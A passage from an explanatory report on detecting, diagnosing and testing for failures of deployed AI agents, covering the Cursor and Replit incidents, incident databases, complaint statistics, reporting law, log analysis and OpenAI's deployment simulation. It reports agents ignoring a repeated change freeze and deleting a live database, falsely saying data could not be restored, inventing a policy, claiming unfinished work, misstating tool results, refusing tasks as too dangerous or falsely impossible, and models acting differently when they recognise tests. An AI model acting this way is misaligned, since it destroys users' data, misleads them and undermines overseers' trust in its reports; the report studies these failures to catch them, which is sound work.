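In April 2025 Cursor, the coding agent, began logging some users out when they switched between devices. Those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot, saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. No such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread on Hacker News and Reddit until Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised for the bot's mistake. Truell later traced the logouts to a security update, according to eWeek.

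The evidence that customers left is weaker than the headlines suggest. In eWeek's account, some users threatened to cancel. Goldman's article opens with "a wave of cancellations" but later mentions only "reports of users cancelling". The AI Incident Database's title for *Incident 1039* describes the invented policy as "Leading to Subscription Cancellations", but the description adds "reportedly". None of the three sources gives the number of cancellations. Some customers who cancelled may have been angrier about the logouts, or about Sam posing as a person, than about the false answer.

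The database dates the incident to 19 April, the day Goldman's article appeared, but Goldman places the events earlier that week. Anyone using the database's date to find the incident's effect on a daily chart of cancellations would start looking a few days too late.

Goldman's article also contains a clearer case of a customer leaving because of a faulty agent, though it is only one person's account. Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a healthcare company, had hit a persistent error in Cursor's coding agent, and support kept sending the same canned reply. "I stopped using it — the agent wasn't working," Warrick told Goldman. Incident 1039 covers the invented policy, so its title, description and classifications do not mention Warrick's experience.

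Cursor could have tested its support bot with questions that its documentation didn't answer, and checked whether the bot said it didn't know or passed the case to a human. The testers wouldn't have needed to predict this particular question, which arose only because of the update. Logging in on two computers before releasing the update might also have revealed the original bug.

### Replit's deleted database

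In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was using it to build. SaaStr said the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Afterward, the agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described it.

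Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He offered a refund and announced several fixes.

Lemkin's comments at the time would have been a poor predictor of whether he would keep using Replit. Tom's Hardware reported that he wouldn't trust it with any further projects. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) shows that he was using it again by 19 July, the day after he announced the deletion. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds, and he carried on. He tried a competitor on 21 July. The next day he wrote that he was "not even a fan" of the company, but SFist (2025) reports that he planned to keep using the app. One reason was that he already knew how it worked.

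By late 2025, SaaStr had built more than ten apps with Replit, and Lemkin was calling Replit's agent part of the team (SaaStr, 2025). His later praise may be biased, since Replit features him in a customer case study, but the apps show that he stayed. Before the deletion, he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. On a retention chart, he would have looked like one of Replit's most satisfied customers throughout. His public complaints revealed the fault, but we can't tell from them whether he would have stayed if Replit hadn't fixed it.

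The public records of the case differ on whether he lost the data. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions "permanent data loss" in its AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page notes that the agent had wrongly claimed that a restore was impossible. The OECD's software writes the summary and other details when an event enters the monitor, so later corrections may never reach the record.

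Replit could have tested for this failure by giving the agent a spare database, telling it to change nothing, and comparing the contents before and after. The agent might have passed a single short run, though, since the deletion came after more than 100 hours of work. Replit could have found the underlying weakness without running the agent. The app used the same database for development and live data, so any mistake during development could destroy real records. Replit's fixes included separating the development and live databases.

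### Why more incidents need not mean a higher failure rate

A database entry can't show whether an agent deletes a database once in a thousand projects or once in ten million. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count of incidents mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely people are to report the harm. If *E* is the number of uses, *h* the share that cause harm and *r* the share of harms that reach the database, the expected count is

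$$N = E \times h \times r$$

Suppose the use of an agent doubles, its failure rate halves, and press interest triples the share of failures that get reported. The number of reported failures then triples, even though the agent has become more reliable.

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern with chatbots. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

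| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The database suggests a sixfold increase in harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations increased much less, and that the risk in each conversation nearly halved. Their estimates are rough because they had to apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for the uncertainty, they concluded with only 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

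Press attention also clusters around a few stories. The same researchers found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A fault at a small provider in Brazil may therefore be missing from these databases even if the same fault at OpenAI would produce several entries.

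A database devoted to agents has the same limitations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of events involving agents. Of these, 285 were researchers' demonstrations or reports of security weaknesses, and only five of those involved actual harm. Another 92 were failures that no attacker had triggered, like the one at Replit, and 87 of those caused harm. The overall share of records involving harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many security researchers publish their findings.

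The choice of sources also affects how common harm appears to be. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raised that share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues warn against using either figure as a failure rate.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a security benchmark in which an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases. An agent could pass every one and still delete a customer's database with no attacker involved. A single incident is enough to reveal a gap like this if it is documented in detail, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases hold mostly high-level information, while the companies themselves can collect much more.

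### Comparing complaints with a reporting odds ratio

Drug safety regulators have long had the same problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and often nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. One solution is to look at the mix of reports instead of the total. If one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug, the regulator investigates.

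The same calculation works for complaints about agents. Suppose a consumer organisation has 4,300 complaints and wants to know whether agent A is unusually likely to claim it has done work that it hasn't. All the numbers are invented.

| | Complaints about false reports of finished work | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | *a* = 60 | *b* = 240 |
| Other agents | *c* = 200 | *d* = 3,800 |

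The reporting odds ratio is

$$ROR = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{60 \times 3800}{240 \times 200} = 4.75$$

The odds that a complaint concerns a false report are 4.75 times as high for agent A as for the others. The approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\exp\left(\ln ROR \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}\right)$$

which runs from about 3.5 to 6.5. A common rule in drug monitoring is to flag a combination for investigation if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Agent A easily meets that test.

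The organisation can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use each agent. If agent A's users double and the new ones complain in the same way as the old ones, *a* and *b* both double and the ratio stays at 4.75. It also stays the same if agent A's users are generally more likely to complain.

But the ratio can be high for an agent that rarely makes the mistake. Suppose agent A completed a million tasks, as did the other agents combined. Agent A then drew 60 complaints about false reports per million tasks, while the others drew 200. Its ratio is high only because its users complain so little about everything else. If users of all the agents were equally likely to complain about a false report, agent A would be the one that makes false reports least often.

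Publicity can also distort the ratio. If a newspaper story about agent A's false reports prompts 120 more users to complain about old cases, the ratio rises to 14.25 without any change in the agent. If an outage draws 500 complaints about agent A, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and the false reports become harder to notice. Differences in the agents' work may also affect the ratio. A developer can check whether code runs, while a traveller may wait weeks to learn that a refund never arrived, so false reports by coding agents may draw more complaints even if they are no more common.

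Some high ratios will also be due to chance. With 20 agents and 50 complaint types, there are 1,000 combinations, and about 25 would have a confidence interval entirely above 1 even if the agents were identical. A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the 60 complaints and check them against the agent's records, but it doesn't prove that agent A has a fault.

Public incident databases are poorly suited to this method because they combine many complaints about one event into a single record. A provider's own complaint log would work better. It would be especially useful for comparing a new version of an agent with the previous one, since both versions have similar users and do similar work.

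### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps that voluntary complaints leave, but current reporting duties cover few ordinary failures. The EU AI Act has two such duties, both limited to "serious incidents", which are those that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

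| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025; EU enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Originally 2 August 2026; see below |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Critical safety incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |

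The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and policing. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a lift. Those rules define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will have little practical effect before those dates.

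SB 53 sets a higher threshold. Developers must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tampering with them, or loss of control over a model if the incident causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Developers normally have 15 days to tell California's emergency services office, but they must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

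None of the three cases would clearly have met these thresholds, even if the laws had applied at the time. Air Canada's chatbot cost one traveller about C$650. Cursor's support bot caused confusion and perhaps some cancellations. Replit's agent came closest because it destroyed property, but Lemkin recovered the data, and a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system under the EU Act. The agent's false claim about restoring the data wouldn't have counted as deception under SB 53, because it misled a customer rather than the model's developer.

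Some agent failures would qualify, such as an agent that breaches anti-discrimination law by rejecting job applicants because of their ethnicity. Its provider would have to report this once the high-risk rules apply. The applicants might never suspect anything, so the legal duty to report could reveal misbehaviour that complaints and abandonment would not.

Even then, the public might not hear about it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports it receives, and that SB 53 doesn't require public disclosure of incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues expect these laws to add little to the public data, so outsiders still depend on people like Moffatt and Lemkin, who kept the evidence and were willing to complain publicly.

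## Turning a warning signal into a diagnosed fault and a release test

Unlike outsiders, a company that runs an agent can use its own logs to trace a warning signal to a fault. Suppose the airline releases a new version of its agent, and the rate of repeat contact within seven days rises from the usual 8% to 11%. Before changing the agent, the airline needs to find out whether the rise is real, which sessions it comes from and what went wrong in them.

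### Setting an alarm and locating the rise

The airline first needs an alarm that allows for normal variation. Suppose the weekly rate over the past 20 weeks averaged 8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 9.8%, so a rate of 11% triggers it. The airline should calculate the standard deviation from past weekly rates rather than from the number of sessions alone. With 5,000 sessions a week, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, but storms and school holidays increase the variation.

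If the airline checks 20 signals every week and their variation is normally distributed, this threshold produces one or two false alarms a year. A threshold of two standard deviations would produce about 24. The threshold is too low if most of the rises that trigger the alarm disappear before anyone acts on them, and too high if complaints regularly arrive before the alarm goes off.

Normal variation in a failure rate can be larger than the effect of a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions while they were in use, so not all of this variation was random.

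Next, the airline splits the sessions by task and version. Suppose that 5% of travellers with simple questions normally come back, compared with 20% of those who want to change a flight, and that flight changes make up a fifth of sessions. The overall rate is then the usual 8%. If a storm doubles the share of flight changes to two-fifths, the overall rate rises to 11% although the agent is no worse at either task. The overall rate would also reach 11% if the mix stayed the same and the rate for flight changes rose from 20% to 35%, but only this second case suggests a fault.

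Splitting by version requires some travellers to still be using the old version, which is one reason to release changes in stages. The log must also record which model, instructions and tools each session used. Otherwise, a fault in one component can look like a general decline, as happened when three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times.

### Reading sessions that raised no alarm

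Suppose the rise comes from flight changes. In one week, the new version handled 1,000 of them, and 350 of the travellers came back. The airline's staff read 100 of those 350 sessions and find that in 60, the agent moved the traveller to the new flight but lost a bag the traveller had paid for. They also read 100 of the 650 sessions where the traveller did not come back, and find the same fault in 14.

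Scaled up, that is 210 lost bags among the travellers who came back and about 91 among those who didn't. If the staff had read only the flagged sessions, they would have missed almost a third of the cases, and those travellers would have found out at the airport. The estimate of 91 is rough because it is based on 14 cases in a sample of 100, and the true number could be between about 50 and 145.

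Engineers can also use the unflagged sessions to rule out false explanations. If the booking system was slow in 80% of the flagged sessions, an engineer might blame the delay. But if it was just as slow in 80% of the unflagged sessions, the delay doesn't explain why some travellers came back. The lost bag is a better candidate because it appears in 60% of the flagged sessions and 14% of the unflagged ones.

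In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend checking what a detector did not flag. In their example, they were investigating why AI agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. They read some of the logs and found agents declining key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were phrased differently, so they replaced the search with an AI judge. By comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, they found a further kind of refusal, in which the agent gave up and claimed that the task was impossible.

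Reviewers can also see what they expect to see, so Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the detector's result from them and presenting sessions in random order. If two reviewers often disagree about whether a session contains the fault, the definition of the fault is probably too vague.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The log of an agent's steps, called a trajectory, can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for one long task, and most of them are irrelevant to any given failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). A failure also often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. The tool AgentRx addresses this by checking each step against the agent's policies and the rules for using its tools. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), it uses the violations to locate the first failure from which the agent could not recover.

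*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that starts from users' reactions. It uses three AI agents: the first looks for signs of dissatisfaction, the second traces the problem back through the trajectory, and the third checks the suspected source and proposes a correction for a person to approve. The system looks for faults not in the model itself but in the material that guides the agent under review, such as its instructions, procedures and reference documents.

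In one of TRACE's invented examples, a clerk asks an agent to check a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent follows a written procedure that requires extra review only for invoices above $50,000. Company policy had lowered that limit to $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. Every tool works, the agent approves the invoice, and the clerk returns later to complain that auditors have objected to the payment. TRACE compares what the clerk expected with what the agent did and works backwards. Two database searches had returned warnings, but the agent ignored them because the procedure didn't require it to check those fields. The outdated procedure is the earliest error, so TRACE recommends updating it.

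The first agent gives each sign of dissatisfaction a confidence between 0 and 1. The software multiplies this by a fixed weight and keeps the highest result:

$$c = \max_s\,(w_s \times \text{conf}_s)$$

It passes the session on for diagnosis if *c* is at least 0.7.

| Signal | Weight | Confidence needed to reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 1.0 | None, since any failure passes |
| User corrects the agent | 1.0 | 0.7 |
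| User rephrases, repeats the request or asks what the agent meant | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| User is frustrated, changes the subject or gives up | 0.5 | Cannot reach 0.7 |

The formula takes the highest score instead of adding the scores, so weak signals never accumulate. If a user is clearly frustrated, changes the subject and then writes "forget it", but gives no stronger signal, the session scores at most 0.5 and TRACE would ignore it.

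The paper is inconsistent about users who leave. The table's weights come from the description of the detector's prompt, where giving up counts for 0.5 and can't trigger a diagnosis on its own. But the paper also lists abrupt session endings, along with a thumbs-down, as explicit, high-confidence signals, and says that any explicit signal sends the session for diagnosis. A company that copied the system would get very different results depending on which description it followed.

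Many users who leave abruptly are satisfied. If TRACE treated every abrupt ending as strong evidence of dissatisfaction, it would search for the causes of failures that never happened. A silent departure also gives the second agent little to work with, because its search starts by comparing the original agent's actions with the user's correction. The third agent offers some protection because it can conclude that nothing needs changing. But when a conversation ends abruptly, a company would do better to check whether the task was completed and start a diagnosis only if it wasn't.

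Zhao and colleagues tested TRACE on 75 artificial conversations, 60 with a planted fault and 15 without. The first agent identified all the dissatisfied users with no false alarms, but so did a model that was only asked whether the user was dissatisfied. The test was therefore too easy to show whether the list of signals helps. A harder test would include both satisfied and dissatisfied users who leave without comment.

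The second agent identified the exact step that introduced the fault in 72.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%), but in only 40% of ten longer trajectories. The third agent chose both the right file and the right kind of change in 82% of cases. Its rate can be higher than the second agent's because it reads the files itself and often recovers from a wrong diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues call the 82% "fix effectiveness", but it measures whether the recommendation matched the planted fault. It doesn't show that an agent worked properly after the change, or that TRACE would do as well on real faults, which may have several causes or causes outside the files.

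### Reproducing the fault and removing changes

A diagnosis is a guess until someone can reproduce the fault. The airline's engineers rerun the faulty sessions on a copy of the booking system, with each booking restored to its state at the time of the session. If the agent loses the bag in 30% of attempts, ten reruns will almost certainly show the fault. If it loses the bag in only 5% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will all miss the fault, and the engineers would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

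If many reruns work but travellers keep reporting lost bags, the test copy probably differs from the live system. The Claude Code caching bug, for instance, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

Once the engineers can reproduce the fault, they can remove the new version's changes one at a time. Suppose it has a new model and a new instruction to finish tasks quickly. The engineers run each combination 100 times and count the lost bags:

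| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 2 |
| New model | 2 | 30 |

Removing either the new model or the new instruction almost eliminates the fault. If the engineers restored the old model first and stopped there, they would blame the model and keep an instruction that might cause the same fault with the next model. They can avoid this by testing each change separately on the old version, which shows that neither does much harm alone. OpenAI believes the changes in its sycophantic GPT-4o update interacted in a similar way. If removing one change only halves the number of lost bags, there may be two separate faults with the same symptom.

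### Repairing the agent and keeping the test

The airline could delete the new instruction, or it could have ordinary software move the bag whenever the flight changes. The second repair is safer because it doesn't rely on the agent to move the bag. Either repair could break something else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without evaluations keep finding problems only after release and creating new failures when they fix old ones. If the repaired agent starts to fail on the sound sessions from the earlier sample, the repair has caused a new fault.

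The engineers then turn the fault into a permanent test. The agent has to change a flight for a traveller with a paid bag, and a program checks the booking afterwards. The test should fail on the faulty version, which shows that it detects the fault, and pass on the repaired one. It should also include variations, such as two bags or a bag added halfway through the conversation, because a repair can fix only the original case.

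In an example from Anthropic's training material, such a test blocks the release of a change that would have written a customer's phone number to a log. Anthropic also suggests tracking how long it takes to turn a failure in live use into a permanent test. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes tests that replay real users' projects at Descript, which makes audio and video editing software. The team uses signs of user dissatisfaction to guide this work and gets results on quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change.

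Running every test becomes expensive as the collection grows. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) proposes running a smaller set of tasks that represents the range of steps agents take. This could save money on general benchmarks, but the airline should probably keep every test that came from a serious real failure. A flight change with a bag looks much like one without, so a method that removes similar tasks could easily drop the test with the bag.

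After releasing the repair, the airline checks the bookings and then the rate of repeat contacts. If the bags are still on the bookings but the rate stays at 11%, there is another fault to find. A fall in the rate would be only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the airline started investigating after an unusually bad week and the next week would probably have been better anyway. For a fair comparison, the airline can first give the repair to a randomly chosen half of travellers. According to InfoQ, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts after the Claude Code faults, along with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

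### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A test built from a past failure won't reveal a new kind of failure. To look for those before a release, OpenAI replays real conversations with the new model, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It introduced the method in June 2026 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

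1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated system search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind, count how often it occurs and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

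OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It made the forecasts for the three earlier models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it revised its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results.

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. For example, if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast of 15 would be off by that factor. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies for five kinds of misbehaviour that matter for agents as well as chatbots.

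| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Presenting facts as true despite reasoning that they aren't | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

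The first row is the method's best result because the method predicted that false statements about tools would triple. Users may not notice such statements, so a company that waited for complaints might have learned of the increase much later, if at all.

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in this ChatGPT traffic. An audit of simulated conversations would have found it before the release, but OpenAI only established this afterwards. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for the same behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and OpenAI may be able to fix these differences.

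OpenAI also compared the method with its usual tests, which use prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so the tests predicted no change. The simulation was better, but 13 cases are too few to say by how much.

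Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than the simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. It is still worth running, because a forecast of no change can never predict a rise. A predicted rise is a reason for a company to read the replies behind it.

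### Models that recognise a test

Realistic conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%. The obvious clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py.

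A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend), compared with 0.018% in real use. Judging by this reasoning, thoughts about being evaluated also appeared to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations. A good score on a traditional alignment test may therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats customers.

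### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for agents because their actions change things. If the airline replayed last month's sessions on its live booking system, the new agent might cancel real flights. The airline can avoid this by using a copy of the system, but a coding agent may use hundreds of tools and websites, which would be harder to copy.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The model could also run some commands on the copied code and return the real results.

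To test how realistic the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. This is encouraging for agents, but the sessions came from employees of an AI company, who may write clearer requests than an airline's customers.

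### What replay misses

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles 100 million messages a day could have up to 500 such cases daily. Discovering an unknown kind of misbehaviour is harder than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues calculate that, with about 700,000 conversations, they could be 95% confident of finding a new kind only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. The calculation assumes that the audit notices anything that appears ten times. To find rarer and more dangerous failures, a company has to design tests that provoke them.

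Replay also omits users who have already left. Suppose a tenth of an agent's sessions involve a difficult task on which it fails 20% of the time, and it fails on 2% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 3.8%. If half of the people with the difficult task stop using the agent, a replay of the remaining sessions will forecast a rate of 2.9%, and the agent will seem to have improved only because those people left.

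Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent conversations may give the best forecasts, since they most resemble what users will ask next. A company could use those conversations to forecast rates and keep a separate set of older sessions from users who left. If the new version still fails on the older sessions, the company has little reason to expect those users to return.

Users who stay may also change what they ask for. When an agent gets better at booking flights, travellers may start asking it to plan whole trips, and last month's logs contain few such requests. Each replay stops after one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted. A traveller who accepted the old agent's answer might have argued with the new agent's. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misbehaviour in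 single replies, not whether users eventually got what they wanted.

### Building tests from what companies need

Another approach is to ask businesses what they need an agent to do. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven companies to turn their real requirements into 94 tasks. The researchers spent about a month with each company, meeting at least once a week. They then put each task into a standard form, with its documents and a scoring program. They tried the tasks on leading agents and revised them with the company, usually three or four times.

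The meetings mattered because companies often left out what they considered obvious. One company said it needed to convert Word documents into a data format. But the agent also had to work out the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to the right form fields and check the results against constraints. An agent that passed a test of the original request could still have been useless to that company.

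The best combination, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, so the harness made a large difference. Newer models would probably score higher, but customers' standards can also rise above those of a fixed test. Several companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved. A customer may therefore become dissatisfied with an agent that works as well as it did when the contract began.

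Unlike replay, AlphaEval can cover work that no user has yet given to an agent. But its 94 tasks are far too few to measure rare failures, and the companies' managers may not know what frustrates the people who use the agent. The airline could combine the two methods by replaying its logs to estimate how often the agent fails and interviewing customers who left to find out which tasks are missing from the logs.

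### A rule for pausing a rollout

Even with good tests, the airline will sometimes have to decide whether to stop a release before it knows what is wrong. One simple rule is to pause if the expected harm from continuing is greater than the cost of pausing:

$$q \times f \times n \times c > K$$

Here *q* is the probability that the suspected fault is real, and *f* is the extra share of sessions it would affect compared with the old version. *n* is the number of sessions the airline expects before its engineers finish investigating, *c* is the harm per case, and *K* is the cost of pausing. Suppose *n* is 20,000 and *K* is $5,000. All the figures in the table are invented.

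| Suspected fault | Probability that it is real | Extra sessions affected | Harm per case | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | 95% | 30% | $0.10 | $570 | Continue |
| Lost bags | 80% | 6% | $50 | $48,000 | Pause |
| Passport details sent to a stranger | 20% | 0.005% | $200,000 | $40,000 | Pause |

The airline is almost certain that replies are slower, but it should continue because the delay does little harm. It should pause because of the report about passport details, even though that report is probably mistaken. The fault would affect about one session in 20,000, too few to show up in the churn rate, and waiting for customers to leave would expose more of them to it.

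Some harms shouldn't go into the formula. If a credible report suggests that an agent could injure someone or permanently destroy important data, the company should pause after the first case. A report is credible if the logs support it or if engineers can't quickly rule it out. Engineers can then work out how common the fault is while nobody is exposed to it.

If the fault was severe, the company should end such a pause only when it has found the cause, repaired it and added a test that fails on the old version. A clean trial isn't enough, because it can miss a rare fault. If an agent completes *n* independent sessions without the fault, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean sessions, the fault could still occur in almost one of every 1,000 sessions, which would be acceptable for slow replies but not for leaked passports.

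## Protecting privacy and giving outsiders access

The more precisely a company wants to know what went wrong, the more personal data it needs. To find the lost-bag fault, the airline's staff had to read travellers' conversations and look up their bookings. Counting the travellers who came back required much less personal data.

| Task | Data it requires | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
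| Count cancelled accounts | Account number, start date, end date | Which organisations are customers |
| Measure repeat contact or retention | A code for each user, with the date and subject of each session | One person's history of problems |
| Compare versions of the agent | The same, plus the version, tools and error codes | Little more |
| Check whether the task succeeded | Booking or payment records | Travel and spending |
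| Diagnose the fault | The full conversation, files, tool calls and their results | Passport numbers, illnesses, trade secrets |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a reason to start at the top of this table. A company must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. It may keep only the data it needs for that purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. An airline that collected chats to change bookings has a good case for using some of them to find out why the changes fail. It would have a weaker case for letting its provider train a general-purpose model on them. The rule on minimising data is also a reason to read only a sample of sessions, as the airline's staff did when they found the fault by reading 200 of 1,000 sessions.

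### Linking sessions can identify a person

To calculate retention, a company has to know whether someone who used the agent in January used it again in March. It can replace names with random codes, but the linked records of one person's use can still identify them.

Suppose a million travellers each contact the agent on three random days in a year, and the data links each traveller's sessions. Someone who knows one of the days a colleague used the agent would find about 8,200 matching histories. Knowing two days leaves about 45, and knowing all three usually leaves only the colleague's. If the sessions weren't linked, each would be one of thousands from the same day.

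Anthropic avoids linking users' records over time when it shares usage data with outside researchers. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each study uses a new random sample from a different period, so combining studies does little to identify anyone. Anthropic would have to reconsider the risks if it supported research that followed users over time, as a study of departures must. It judges its releases by three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board: nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual. A linked history of one user's activity can easily fail the first criterion.

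One way to protect users' privacy is to calculate the outcome early and delete the dates. A record of whether a user came back in each of four weeks has only 16 possible patterns, so most users share theirs with many others. But the company then can't answer new questions that depend on the dates, such as whether users left after a particular outage.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Companies can also learn from conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and now calls Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

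1. **Extract features.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Ordinary software counts things like the number of turns.
2. **Cluster.** Software converts the answers to one of the questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups the conversations with similar answers.
3. **Apply minimum sizes.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
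4. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
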